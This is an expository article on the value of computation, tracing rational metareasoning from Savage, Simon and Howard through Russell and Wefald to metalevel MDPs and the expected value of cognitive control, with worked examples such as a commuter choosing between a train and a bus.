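# The value of computation: deciding when to think more from expected gain

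## Thinking as an action with a price

The value of computation is how much an agent can expect further thinking to improve a decision, minus what the agent gives up to do that thinking. The idea comes from decision analysis and artificial intelligence, where programmers needed rules for when a machine should stop calculating and act. Psychologists and neuroscientists later used it to explain how people ration attention, memory and planning. In this literature, a computation is one internal step of thinking, such as imagining an outcome or recalling a past event. It changes the thinker's beliefs but not the outside world.

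A woman has an appointment across town and can go by train or by bus. The train gets her there on time half the time. She has often taken the bus but has never kept count of how often it was on time. Offhand, she thinks it is equally likely to be a reliable line, on time for two trips in three, or a poor one, on time for one trip in three. She can leave now, or she can spend another minute trying to remember how a particular bus trip went. The memory might change her choice, but she will leave later. When is the extra minute worth it?

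Decision theory's standard rule for choosing between the train and the bus is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the largest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule its modern foundation in 1944. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, they proved that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions (a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and independence from whatever the options have in common) chooses as if maximising expected utility.

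Suppose arriving on time is worth $36 to the woman and arriving late is worth nothing, using money as a measure of utility. The train is then worth half of that, or $18. A reliable bus would be worth $24 and a poor one $12, so a bus of unknown quality is also worth $18, and she has no reason to prefer either the train or the bus.

Suppose she now recalls one trip, and that whatever trip comes to mind is a fair sample. If the bus was on time, the reliable line becomes twice as likely as the poor one, the expected value of the bus rises to $20, and she takes it. If the bus was late, its expected value falls to $16, and she takes the train for $18. The two cases are equally likely, so her decision is worth $19 on average with the memory and $18 without it. If she is going to leave right afterwards, recalling the trip is worthwhile as long as it costs her less than $1. If the train had been on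 time nine days in ten, the same memory would have been worth nothing, because even a reliable bus would not have been better than the train.

The standard theory doesn't account for the resources that thinking uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, raised this problem in 1967 by imagining a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory's postulates imply that a rational person acts on every logical consequence of what they know, so this person should calculate the digit even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected, but could not prove, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

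### Attention has a price too

Recalling bus trips takes time, but other mental work takes concentration. Psychologists use the term cognitive control for the processes that direct attention, thought and response towards a goal, overriding automatic tendencies where needed. The best-known way to study it is the Stroop task, which John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. A participant sees the word RED in green ink and has to name the ink colour. Literate adults read the word automatically, so they have to attend to the colour and hold back the word. They answer more slowly, and make more mistakes, than when the word and ink match.

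The Stroop task raises the same question as the bus, although it involves no options to evaluate or sums to work out. Concentrating harder makes the correct answer more likely, but people find it tiring. If a dollar depends on each answer, the effort may well be worthwhile. If nothing is at stake, it may be better to accept an occasional mistake. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory studies in which people adjusted their control and effort to the rewards, the costs, and how much the effort would help.

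### States, hidden facts and beliefs

Working out how long an agent should think requires a model of sequential decisions, usually a Markov decision process. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) defines this process by five ingredients: a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the expected reward for each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. In backgammon, for example, a player about to move needs to know the position and the dice, but not how the pieces got there.

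A solution to such a process is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, which may require a loss now for a gain several steps later. This matters for thinking because a single thought is often useful only through the thoughts that follow it.

The woman in the hall cannot see whether the bus line is reliable, which is the fact that matters most to her. Her problem is partially observable, unlike backgammon, where players can see the board. She gets evidence about the true state but never observes the state itself. She does have a belief state, a summary of everything she currently believes, including how good she thinks each option is.

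She can summarize her memories in one number, the count of good ones minus the count of bad ones. A punctual trip is twice as probable on a reliable line as on a poor one, and a late trip is half as probable, so each good memory doubles the odds that the line is reliable and each bad memory halves them. After *s* good memories and *f* bad ones, the odds are 2 to the power (*s* − *f*). Three good memories and two bad ones therefore give her the same odds as one good memory.

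| Good memories minus bad | Probability that the bus is reliable | Worth of taking the bus | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/5 | $14.40 | train ($18) |
| −1 | 1/3 | $16.00 | train ($18) |
| 0 | 1/2 | $18.00 | either |
| +1 | 2/3 | $20.00 | bus |
| +2 | 4/5 | $21.60 | bus |

The probabilities come from an example by Hay and colleagues, in which a program runs simulations of an uncertain option instead of recalling trips. She knows which row of the table she is in, though she does not know the truth about the bus. Replacing the hidden states with belief states therefore turns a partially observable problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. In this process, each thinking action moves the agent from one row to another and carries a penalty, and one further action ends the thinking and takes the option that looks best.

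Remembering a bus trip also differs from taking one. If she rides a poor line to learn about it, she arrives late, but remembering a late trip does her no more harm than remembering a pleasant one. Hay and colleagues emphasize this difference because programmers had been guiding game-playing programs with algorithms that mathematicians designed for real trial and error. Those algorithms avoid options that look bad, which is sensible when bad trials have real consequences but wasteful when the trials are only simulated. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they were designed for trials that never end.

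### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

The objection that real agents cannot calculate as the theory requires predates Savage's bet on π. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform the calculations of classical theory in choices of any complexity. He argued that some constraints on a decision come from the person deciding, including limited computing capacity. He proposed looking for an outcome that is good enough. A person selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a version of this on chess, where sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal variations, and needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

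Simon noticed that when information is costly, deciding how much to gather is part of the decision. But he wrote in a footnote that one advantage of the good-enough procedure is that nobody has to estimate that cost. The work that led to the value of computation instead estimated this cost.

In 1966 Ronald Howard supplied the basic tool, a theory of the value of information, in which a piece of information is worth as much as it improves the decision that follows. *The Value of Information in War* illustrates this with a 10% chance that heavy rain will ruin a $500 suit, which makes the expected loss from going out without an umbrella $50. If an umbrella costs $20, buying one is the better choice when there is no forecast. With a perfect forecast, the suit's owner would buy one only when rain was coming, spending $2 on average. The forecast is therefore worth $18, the difference between $20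 and $2.

A calculation can change a decision just as a forecast can, even though it brings in no outside information. In 1968, James Matheson used Howard's theory to study the economic value of analysis. According to Hay and colleagues, he noted that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem that decision theory can solve. I. J. Good, a British statistician, independently proposed the same idea that year for deciding which lines of play a chess program should search. Good had remarked as early as 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, and he later used the term "Type II rationality" for the behaviour of an agent that optimally accounts for the time and effort of thinking.

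The next steps came from artificial intelligence. Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) is about programs that advise doctors. Exact reasoning about diseases and symptoms can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the patient may not be able to wait. Horvitz defined the net value of computation as the gain in the decision itself minus the losses that come with the reasoning. Delay was the obvious source of loss, but a doctor's inability to follow the program's reasons could be another. It follows that a rough method can be the rational choice, even for someone who fully accepts expected utility, whenever the full analysis would arrive too late to be worth its greater accuracy. Horvitz was less happy with Simon's good-enough rules, because in high-stakes decisions they might fall far short of what a more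 careful analysis could achieve.

In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a sequence of decisions. They gave a program that played Othello an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, so that it could compare possible computations before doing any of them, and used this to control its search. Hay and colleagues call the results encouraging. In this approach, called rational metareasoning, a program chooses computations by their value, as one chooses actions by their expected utility. This does not remove Savage's worry altogether, because working out the value of a computation also takes computation.

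### A different standard for judging people

Psychologists also had reason to consider the effort of thinking. By the usual standard, a person who ignores relevant evidence or relies on a rule of thumb is irrational. But Amos Tversky, who documented many such lapses, warned in 1969 that nobody could draw definite conclusions about human rationality without considering how much effort it takes to evaluate the alternatives. Once that effort is counted, a method that breaks the classical rules may be the better one.

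A later essay at Edge, an online forum for scientists, takes this argument further and suggests that research on human error may have been "comparing people to the wrong standard". For example, a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach. The essay instead recommends bounded optimality, a standard from artificial intelligence that covers both the quality of a decision and the time it takes. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into a research programme for psychology in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They try to explain the mind's workings as the best use of limited computational resources, and argue that this can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

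This standard is more realistic, but it is also easier to satisfy. A researcher who chooses the cost of thinking after seeing the behaviour can make almost any amount of thinking look rational, by assuming a high cost for someone who decides hastily and a low cost for someone who dithers. Russek and colleagues observe that most existing studies assume the cost of computation rather than measure it.

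Economists have often followed Milton Friedman in holding that a model may describe people as behaving *as if* they were maximising something, whether or not they actually calculate it. Simon wanted to know the procedure people actually use. Rational metareasoning, as psychologists use it, starts closer to Friedman. Russek and colleagues stress that the theory requires people only to behave roughly as if they had weighed costs and benefits, without having to do so explicitly, and that various shortcuts could produce this behaviour. For example, at 25 cents a memory, the best possible rule for the woman in the hall is to keep remembering until good trips outnumber bad ones by two, or bad ones outnumber good ones by two, and then leave. She might have worked this out from the price, or picked it up as a habit without ever thinking about the price. An observer who saw only when she left and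 which way she went could not tell the difference.

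## Deriving the value of one more computation

The woman's best rule for recalling bus trips depends on what each memory costs. At 25 cents each, she should keep recalling trips until good memories outnumber bad ones by two, or the reverse, but at $2 each she should leave at once. Hay and colleagues derive rules of this kind by treating the choice of what to think about as its own Markov decision process, which later authors call a metalevel MDP. The word "metalevel" distinguishes decisions about thinking from decisions about the world, such as whether to take the bus.

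### The metalevel MDP

A state in this process consists of the computations done so far and their results. These determine what the agent believes, so the state serves as a belief state. In each state the agent can either perform an available computation or stop. A computation reduces the total reward by a fixed amount, *c*, and leads to a new belief state, with probabilities determined by the agent's current beliefs. Stopping ends the process and gives a reward equal to the expected utility of the option that looks best.

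This reward depends only on the agent's beliefs when it chooses. If the woman takes the bus when she values it at $20, her reward is $20 even if the bus turns out to be late. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, point out that this doesn't change the average reward as long as the agent's beliefs are unbiased. The value of a rule for thinking is then the expected utility of the option it leads the agent to choose, minus *c* times the expected number of computations.

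Let Q(*b*, *k*) be the expected total from doing computation *k* in belief state *b* and making the best possible decisions about thinking from then on. Let Q(*b*, stop) be the reward for stopping in *b*. The value of computation is the difference:

VOC(*k*, *b*) = Q(*b*, *k*) − Q(*b*, stop)

The agent should do the computation with the highest VOC if that VOC is positive, and otherwise stop. This rule is optimal because Q includes everything that could follow from the computation, with all its costs.

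Q(*b*, *k*) is the average value of the belief states the computation could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, minus *c*. The value of a belief state is the larger of the reward for stopping there and the highest Q of any computation. Each value therefore depends on the values of later belief states, and this relation is called the Bellman equation. If the number of possible computations is limited, one can start from the point where the agent has to stop and work backwards.

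The table below gives the results for the woman at 25 cents a memory.

| Good memories minus bad | Stop now | Recall another trip, then continue optimally | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | $18.00 | $17.81 | −$0.19 |
| −1 | $18.00 | $18.15 | +$0.15 |
| 0 | $18.00 | $18.90 | +$0.90 |
| +1 | $20.00 | $20.15 | +$0.15 |
| +2 | $21.60 | $21.41 | −$0.19 |

The VOC is highest when the two options are level. It turns negative once either option leads by two, so under the rule she leaves at that point.

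Definitions differ in which costs they subtract. Callaway and colleagues subtract the cost of the whole optimal sequence of computations that *k* begins, as in the formula above. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) also counts the improvement from continuing optimally, but subtracts only the cost of *k* itself. Read literally, this definition omits the cost of later computations, so it can assign a positive value to thinking whose total cost exceeds its benefit. *DeepJEPA* (2026), which describes a planning program that can refine each of its predictions up to four times, compares the gain from one more refinement with the cost of that refinement. This is consistent, but it leaves out what further refinements might add.

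### Thoughts that cannot change the choice

Leaving aside the time and resources it uses, no computation can be expected to make a decision worse. Tuisov (2026) gives a short proof in *Search as Computation Allocation*. The agent can always ignore the result and choose as it would have anyway, so choosing in light of the result must be at least as good on average. This average is over the agent's own beliefs, so a computation can still do harm if those beliefs are badly wrong.

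A computation has no gain if none of its possible results would change what the agent does. Russell used this fact to save work in an Othello program in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013, originally from 1990). The program searches a tree of moves and replies. A position in the tree is irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could change which move looks best from the current position. Suppose the program already knows one strong reply to a move it doesn't favour. Finding a second strong reply could only make the move look worse, so there is no reason to search for one.

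One has to be careful about what counts as a change of choice, because some decisions come in stages. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, imagine two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. A visitor chooses a room and then chooses one box in it. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold $100 or nothing. If the visitor chooses a box blindly, both rooms are worth $50. If the visitor can look inside all the boxes in a room before choosing one, the smaller room is worth $75 and the larger one about $97.

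Now suppose the visitor must choose blindly and has already settled on the larger room, but works out what one of its boxes holds. Working this out will not change the choice of room, but it is still worth $25 because the visitor can take that box if it is full and try another if it is empty. Sezener and Dayan note that a common formula for the value of computation is positive only if the first choice might change. Under that formula, working out the box's contents would have a value of zero.

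The computation that provides the most information is not always the most valuable. Suppose an agent has to guess whether each of two statements is true. The first is as likely to be true as false, and a wrong guess costs one cent. The second has a 10% chance of being true, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Working out the first provides one bit of information and saves the agent half a cent on average, while working out the second provides less than half a bit and saves ten cents on average. Tuisov uses an example of this form to prove that always seeking the most information can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. The two measures agree when the agent's task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. And when the possible losses are limited, a single computation that provides very little information cannot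 be worth much if the agent must act right after it.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Calculating the VOC exactly requires considering every sequence of computations that might follow. A simpler measure is the myopic value, the value of a computation assuming the agent must act right after it. The myopic rule is to keep computing as long as some computation has a positive myopic value after costs.

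A small problem from Hay and colleagues shows how this goes wrong. An agent can choose option A, which is worth 1/2 for certain, or option B, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. At first, the agent considers every probability of success for B from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can simulate B as often as it likes at a cost of *c* each time, and each simulation succeeds with the same probability as B. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected value of B is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

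At the start, B is worth 1/2, the same as A. One simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, B is worth 2/3 and the agent takes it. If it fails, B is worth 1/3 and the agent takes A for 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, which is 1/12 more than the agent expects without the simulation, so the simulation is worth doing if *c* is below 1/12.

Suppose the simulation succeeds, so that B is now worth 2/3. A second simulation has a 2/3 chance of success, which would raise B to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of failure, which would lower it to 1/2. Even after a failure, B would be no worse than A, so the agent would have no reason to switch. B's expected value after the second simulation is 2/3, the same as now. The second simulation therefore has a myopic value of zero before subtracting any penalty for computing, and the myopic rule stops here however small that penalty is.

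But the agent could plan to continue if the second simulation fails. A and B would then be level at 1/2, and a third simulation would be equally likely to raise B to 3/5 or lower it to 2/5. The agent would take B in the first case and A in the second, for an average of 11/20. This plan of up to two more simulations is worth

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 11/20 = 41/60

which is 1/60 more than the 2/3 from stopping. The agent always does the first of these simulations and has a 1/3 chance of needing the other, so the plan takes 4/3 simulations on average. It pays if 4/3 × *c* is less than 1/60, or in other words if *c* is below 1/80.

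If the first simulation had failed, the same plan would also have gained 1/60, because B might still recover. At a cost of 1/100 per simulation, an agent that follows the myopic rule from the start averages 0.573 after costs, while one that adds the plan of up to two more simulations averages 0.577. The difference is small here, but the myopic rule would miss the gain from further simulations even if the cost per simulation were close to zero and a long series of them could find the better option almost every time.

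Subtracting the cost of only one computation from the benefit of a whole plan can make the plan look worthwhile when it isn't. In the example, if each simulation costs 1/70, the plan's gain of 1/60 is larger than the cost of one simulation. But the plan takes 4/3 simulations on average, which cost 2/105, more than the gain.

The myopic rule fails because the second simulation is useful only if there may be a third. Callaway and colleagues note that the rule is optimal when returns diminish, that is, when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. In their example, an official must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits would be so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, while two or more could be. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*,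 Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption was untenable in general but used it in their Othello program, which still soundly beat a standard search method.

### How long the best thinking lasts

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the myopic rule would do another computation, an agent following the optimal rule would too. Doing one computation and then stopping is one of the plans open to the agent, so if that plan is better than stopping now, the best plan must be as well.

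The myopic rule is less dependable when it stops, as the second simulation of B showed. But Hay and colleagues also prove that if the myopic rule would stop in the agent's present state and in every state the agent could reach by thinking further, the optimal rule stops too. An agent can gain from a series of computations only if, at some point in the series, a single computation is worth doing on its own.

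This result limits how long the agent should think about A and B. After *n* simulations, one more can gain at most 1/(4(*n* + 3)), because each new result changes the estimate less as evidence accumulates. Once *n* reaches 1/(4*c*) − 3, this maximum gain is no more than the cost and keeps shrinking, so the agent should never simulate further. If A is worth some other sure amount λ, the limit is λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3, which is never higher. The limit has to be rounded up to a whole number of simulations. For example, at a cost of 1/13 the first formula gives a quarter of a simulation, but one simulation is still worth running because its gain is 1/12.

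At a cost of 1/100, the limit is 22 simulations. The agent could see only 276 combinations of successes and failures within that limit, so a computer can find the optimal rule exactly by working backwards through all of them. The amount of work grows with the square of 1/*c*. Lowering *c* therefore makes the optimal rule harder to find, because longer plans become worth considering.

A more general limit uses the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true value of every option before choosing. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. The expected gain from thinking can't exceed the value of perfect information. If the expected cost of thinking did, the agent would do better to stop at once, and the rule would not be optimal.

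In the bus problem, perfect information means knowing whether the line is reliable, since no memory can reveal more. A woman who knew this would take the bus, worth $24 to her, if it was reliable and the train, worth $18, if it wasn't. That averages $21, so the knowledge is worth $3. Each memory costs 25 cents, so she should expect to recall at most 12 trips, and under her best rule she recalls 3.6 on average.

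This limit applies to the average, and there is no limit on how long she might think on a particular morning. Suppose her good and bad memories are level and the next one is good. The probability that the line is reliable is now 2/3, which makes the probability of a bad memory next 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. A bad memory would take her back to where she started. The same is true if the first memory is bad and the next one is good. Every two memories, therefore, she has a 4/9 chance of being exactly as undecided as before. (Hay and colleagues print this probability as 1/3, but 4/9 follows from the prior they state.)

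The chance that she is still undecided after ten memories is (4/9)^5, or about 1.7%. After twenty it is about 1 in 3,300. The chance shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, so she will eventually stop with probability one.

Hay and colleagues use their example to argue that it can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. About once in 130 mornings, the woman is still undecided after 12 memories. By then she has spent $3, the full value of perfect information, but she should keep going. She can't get the $3 back, and her beliefs are the same as when she started, so another memory is worth as much as the first one was.

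The choice between A and B does have a firm limit because equal numbers of successes and failures do not return the agent to its initial beliefs. After ten of each, B is still worth 1/2, but the agent is now fairly confident that B's chance of success is near 1/2, so one more simulation would hardly change the estimate. The woman considers only two possibilities, so a good memory and a bad one cancel out and leave her as uncertain as before.

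### Why this is not a bandit problem

Game-playing programs have borrowed rules for real trial and error from the theory of bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. In each round, a gambler chooses one of several machines with unknown payouts, and wins or loses money while learning about that machine. An agent that simulates option B learns about the option but does not receive its payoff.

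The two situations call for different measures of performance. A gambler wants low cumulative regret, the total amount lost over all rounds by not playing the best machine. An agent that thinks and then acts wants low simple regret, the amount by which the option it finally chooses falls short of the best one. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares trials of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a skin cream. Each poor treatment harms patients during the trial, whereas the maker of the cream can test as many bad formulas as it likes because only the one it sells matters.

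Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two aims conflict. The smaller the upper bound on a rule's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound they can prove on its simple regret. The best rules for gamblers try each inferior option a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If such a rule guides the simulations, simple regret can fall only polynomially with the number of rounds, whereas it falls exponentially if the agent divides its simulations equally among the options. A few unlucky trials can make the best option look inferior, and a rule that avoids options that look inferior will be slow to correct the mistake.

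The theorem concerns long series of trials. Bubeck and colleagues also found that with a small or moderate number of trials, some bandit rules, which were designed for gamblers, choose better than dividing the trials equally. A program can therefore do well with a bandit rule even though the rule solves a different problem.

The comparison also depends on what the agent gives up to think. Some programs have a fixed number of simulations and lose nothing by using them. Since a computation can't be expected to make the decision worse, such a program has no reason to stop early and only has to choose what to simulate next. If each computation uses up something of value, such as time, the agent must also decide when to stop. Tuisov limits his version of the theory to thinking that affects the outcome only through the final decision and the resources used to reach it. This excludes cases in which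 the agent acts while still thinking, such as a driver looking for the right turning.

### Why there is no fixed ranking of computations

John Gittins proved in 1979 that if the machines in a bandit problem are independent and winnings are discounted by a constant factor each round, the gambler can give each machine a score, called an index, that depends only on what that machine has done so far. The best rule is always to play the machine with the highest index. The metalevel MDP has no such index for computations. If it did, an agent could score each computation separately instead of comparing whole plans.

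Hay and colleagues show with an example that this is impossible in general. There are three options:

- Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, so its expected value is 0.
- Option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, so its expected value is 1.
- Option 3 is a fallback with a known value.

The agent can learn the exact value of option 1 or option 2, at a cost of 0.2 each. Which should it examine first?

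Suppose the fallback is worth 0. Without any thinking, the agent would take option 2. If it examines option 1 first, it has an even chance of finding 1.5 and switching, which gains 0.25 on average, or 0.05 after the cost. Examining option 2 first has a VOC of only 0.0125, because if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25, the agent has nothing better it can count on unless it also examines option 1, at a further cost of 0.2.

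Now suppose the fallback is worth 1. If the agent examines option 2 and finds 0.25, it has something good to fall back on. The VOC of starting with option 2 rises to 0.2, and that of starting with option 1 to 0.1375. The order has reversed, although neither option has changed. The switch happens when the fallback is worth 0.4. An index that depended only on the option being examined could not produce this reversal.

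The fallback's value does, however, affect the decision to stop in an orderly way. Hay and colleagues prove that, for any belief state, the agent should keep thinking exactly when the fallback's value lies within a single range, which may be empty. If the range is not empty, it includes the expected value of the best other option. So if thinking is not worthwhile when the fallback equals that expected value, it is not worthwhile for any other fallback value.

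Economists have studied a problem similar to the three-option example since 1979, when Martin Weitzman described Pandora's problem. A searcher faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays to open each one, and can keep one prize. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) explains that a policy based on a fixed index for each box is optimal if the searcher has to open a box before taking it. A box's index is set so that the prize exceeds it on average by the cost of opening the box, counting any shortfall as zero. In the three-option example, the index is 1.1 for option 1 and 1.35 for option 2. An agent that had to examine an option before taking it should therefore start with option 2, which has the higher index, even when the fallback is worth 0.

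An agent deciding what to do has no such obligation, since it can choose an option it has not examined. Fu and colleagues prove that with this freedom, finding the optimal policy is NP-hard. No known method solves problems of this class both exactly and reasonably fast in every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The optimal policy can still be simple. According to *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022), there is always an optimal policy that uses just two predetermined orders for opening the boxes and switches from one to the other at most once. Both papers also give methods that come as close to the optimal payoff as desired in a reasonable time, although greater accuracy takes longer.

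## Cognitive control as a decision problem over beliefs

The woman in the hall always knows her own belief state, because she only has to count her memories. People often know less about their own mental processes. Someone naming ink colours in the Stroop task has to decide how hard to concentrate without knowing how close they are to blurting out the written word. In *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018) treat this as a decision problem too. They separate a control system, which chooses which processes run and how strongly, from the processes that read words, recall events or compare options.

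### Beliefs about one's own mind

Lieder and colleagues start their derivation with a rat in a maze that has to infer its location from its senses. As with the bus, the rat's problem is partially observable, and replacing the hidden states with the rat's beliefs gives what they call a belief-MDP. They then apply the same construction to the mind. The control system takes the place of the rat, the hidden states include those of the processes it controls, and the actions are control signals that specify what to run or how intensely.

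This gives a metalevel MDP with five parts, M = (S, s₀, C, T, r):

- S is the set of belief states. Each one combines beliefs about the outside world, such as which choices are available, with beliefs about the agent's internal state, such as how good its decision system currently estimates each choice to be.
- s₀ is the belief state at the start.
- C is the set of control signals.
- T(s, c, s′) is the probability that signal c leads from belief state s to belief state s′.
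- r is the reward, r(s, c) = u(X) − cost(s, c), where X is the outcome of the resulting action and u(X) is its utility.

A signal that only prompts more thinking has no outcome yet, so its immediate reward is just its cost. Its benefit comes later, through the belief states it leads to. Lieder and colleagues call the total the expected value of computation:

EVOC(c, s) = Q*(s, c) = E[r(s, c) + V*(s′)]

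This is the Q from the earlier formula for VOC, with V*(s′) as the value of continuing optimally from the next belief state.

EVOC measures total expected value, whereas VOC measures the gain over stopping. Suppose each memory costs 25 cents to recall. When the woman's good and bad memories are equal in number, recalling another trip has an EVOC of $18.90 and a VOC of $0.90. When good memories lead by two, the EVOC rises to $21.41 but the VOC falls to −$0.19. A high EVOC may mean only that the agent is already in a good position. Within one belief state, the two measures rank computations in the same order because VOC subtracts the same amount from each. But an agent that uses EVOC to decide when to stop has to include stopping among the signals it compares.

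Because the internal state is hidden, some computations can serve to check it, which none do in the bus example. A reader might pause to check whether they have taken in the last page. The check takes time and teaches them nothing about the book, but it may show that they need to reread it. Lieder and colleagues suggest modelling such self-monitoring as sensing operations in a metalevel MDP, but leave this for future work.

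### Single steps, settings and whole strategies

The set C can contain very different instructions. The simplest is a single step, such as "simulate option 1", as in the earlier examples. Others specify a degree, such as suppressing the word-reading pathway by 75%.

In the Stroop task, Lieder and colleagues represent control by a number c between 0 and 1. They assume that evidence for a response builds up over time until it reaches a threshold, and that control changes how fast it builds up:

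d = c × d(colour naming) + (1 − c) × m × d(word reading)

The number *m* is +1 if the word and the ink match and −1 if they clash. The person moves towards the right answer if *d* is positive and towards the wrong answer if it is negative.

Suppose word reading is twice as strong as colour naming, with strengths of 2 and 1. When word and ink clash, *d* equals 3c − 2, so the person drifts towards the wrong answer when c is below two thirds. At c = 0.75, word reading is cut to a quarter of its strength and *d* is 0.25, while at full control *d* is 1. When word and ink match, *d* equals 2 − c, so concentrating on the colour only slows the person down. The best value of c therefore depends on how likely a clash is, even if we ignore the effort of control.

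A control signal can also start a whole strategy. Lieder and colleagues borrow the idea of an option from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. An option here is a policy together with a set of states in which it can begin and a condition for when it ends. (The word does not refer to the options a person chooses between, such as the train and the bus.) A single computation is an option that ends after one step, so the controller can compare single computations and whole strategies on the same scale.

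One such strategy for the woman in the hall is "recall trips until good or bad ones lead by two." It leads to a decision worth $19.80 on average and takes an average of 3.6 memories, which cost 90 cents, so its net value is $18.90. The net value of "recall exactly one trip" is $18.75, and that of "recall exactly three" is about $18.69. She can pick the first strategy by comparing these three numbers, without working out what to do after every possible memory. She also avoids the myopic rule's error of stopping too early. But she can do no better than the best strategy on her list.

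Several control signals may also be active at once. One might strengthen attention to the colour while another raises the amount of evidence needed before answering. C then contains combinations of settings, whose number grows quickly with the number of signals. *Cognitive Control as a Multivariate Optimization Problem* (Ritz et al., 2022) later extended the theory in this direction.

### The expected value of control

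Lieder and colleagues built on an earlier theory of control. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain decides how to direct control by weighing its expected payoff against its cost. They describe a control signal by its identity, such as "respond to the colour", and its intensity. Its value is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

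The sum runs over every possible outcome. An outcome's value is its immediate reward plus the EVC of the best next signal, with that EVC multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 because it lies in the future.

Suppose a person on a Stroop trial is right 60% of the time without control, 85% with moderate control and 95% with strong control. Suppose also that moderate control costs the equivalent of 1 cent and strong control 3 cents, and that the choice of control doesn't affect the future. The table gives the EVC in cents for three levels of pay per correct answer.

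| Signal | 2 cents | 10 cents | 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.2 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Moderate control | 0.7 | 7.5 | 24.5 |
| Strong control | −1.1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |

The best intensity rises with the pay, from none to moderate to strong. Greater difficulty can raise or lower it. If the trial became harder, so that the three signals gave 50%, 60% and 90% correct, strong control would be best at 10 cents. If it became almost impossible, with 50%, 52% and 55%, no control would be best. This fits a pattern found in studies of the heart and circulation. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reports that people exert the most effort when a task is hard but possible and success matters enough.

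Shenhav and colleagues divide control into three functions. Monitoring gathers information about how the task is going, specification chooses the control signal, and regulation applies it. In the Stroop task, one useful sign to monitor is conflict, which occurs when the responses to the word and the colour are active at the same time. Conflict suggests that control is too weak, and it can appear before the person makes a mistake. The theory also assigns monitoring and specification to a particular brain region, a claim that needs separate evidence.

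Like the belief-MDP, the 2013 equation counts the value of later signals, but it gives the value of a signal only for a known state, which monitoring has to supply. In the belief-MDP, the state is itself a set of beliefs, so the calculation includes uncertainty about the task or about one's own mind, and a signal can be worth sending for the information it will provide. The formulation also describes control of attention with the same mathematics as the choice of which memory to recall. Lieder and colleagues used it to build a model of how people learn the value of control signals from experience.

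### Where the costs come from

An economist would value time spent thinking by what the thinker could have done with it instead. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, point out that comparing every alternative use could itself be a daunting calculation. They suggest that the brain may keep a running average of the rewards it receives per unit of time and use this average as the value of time. Time is then worth more when the average reward is high. Lieder and colleagues set the value of time at $8 an hour, or about 0.22 cents a second, in their simulations of conflict tasks.

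At that price, half a second costs about a tenth of a cent, which is very little compared with the 10 cents paid for a correct answer. When the word names a different color from its ink, more control can make people both faster and more accurate. If time were the only drawback of control, people should concentrate as hard as they can on every such trial.

A second account attributes the cost of control to overlap between mental processes. If colour naming and verbal reasoning use some of the same neural pathways, the more strongly a person focuses on one, the less they can do of the other. *A Formal Approach to Modeling the Cost of Cognitive Control* (2017) extends this to any number of tasks, with one cost for the intensity of the control signals and another for interaction between the tasks.

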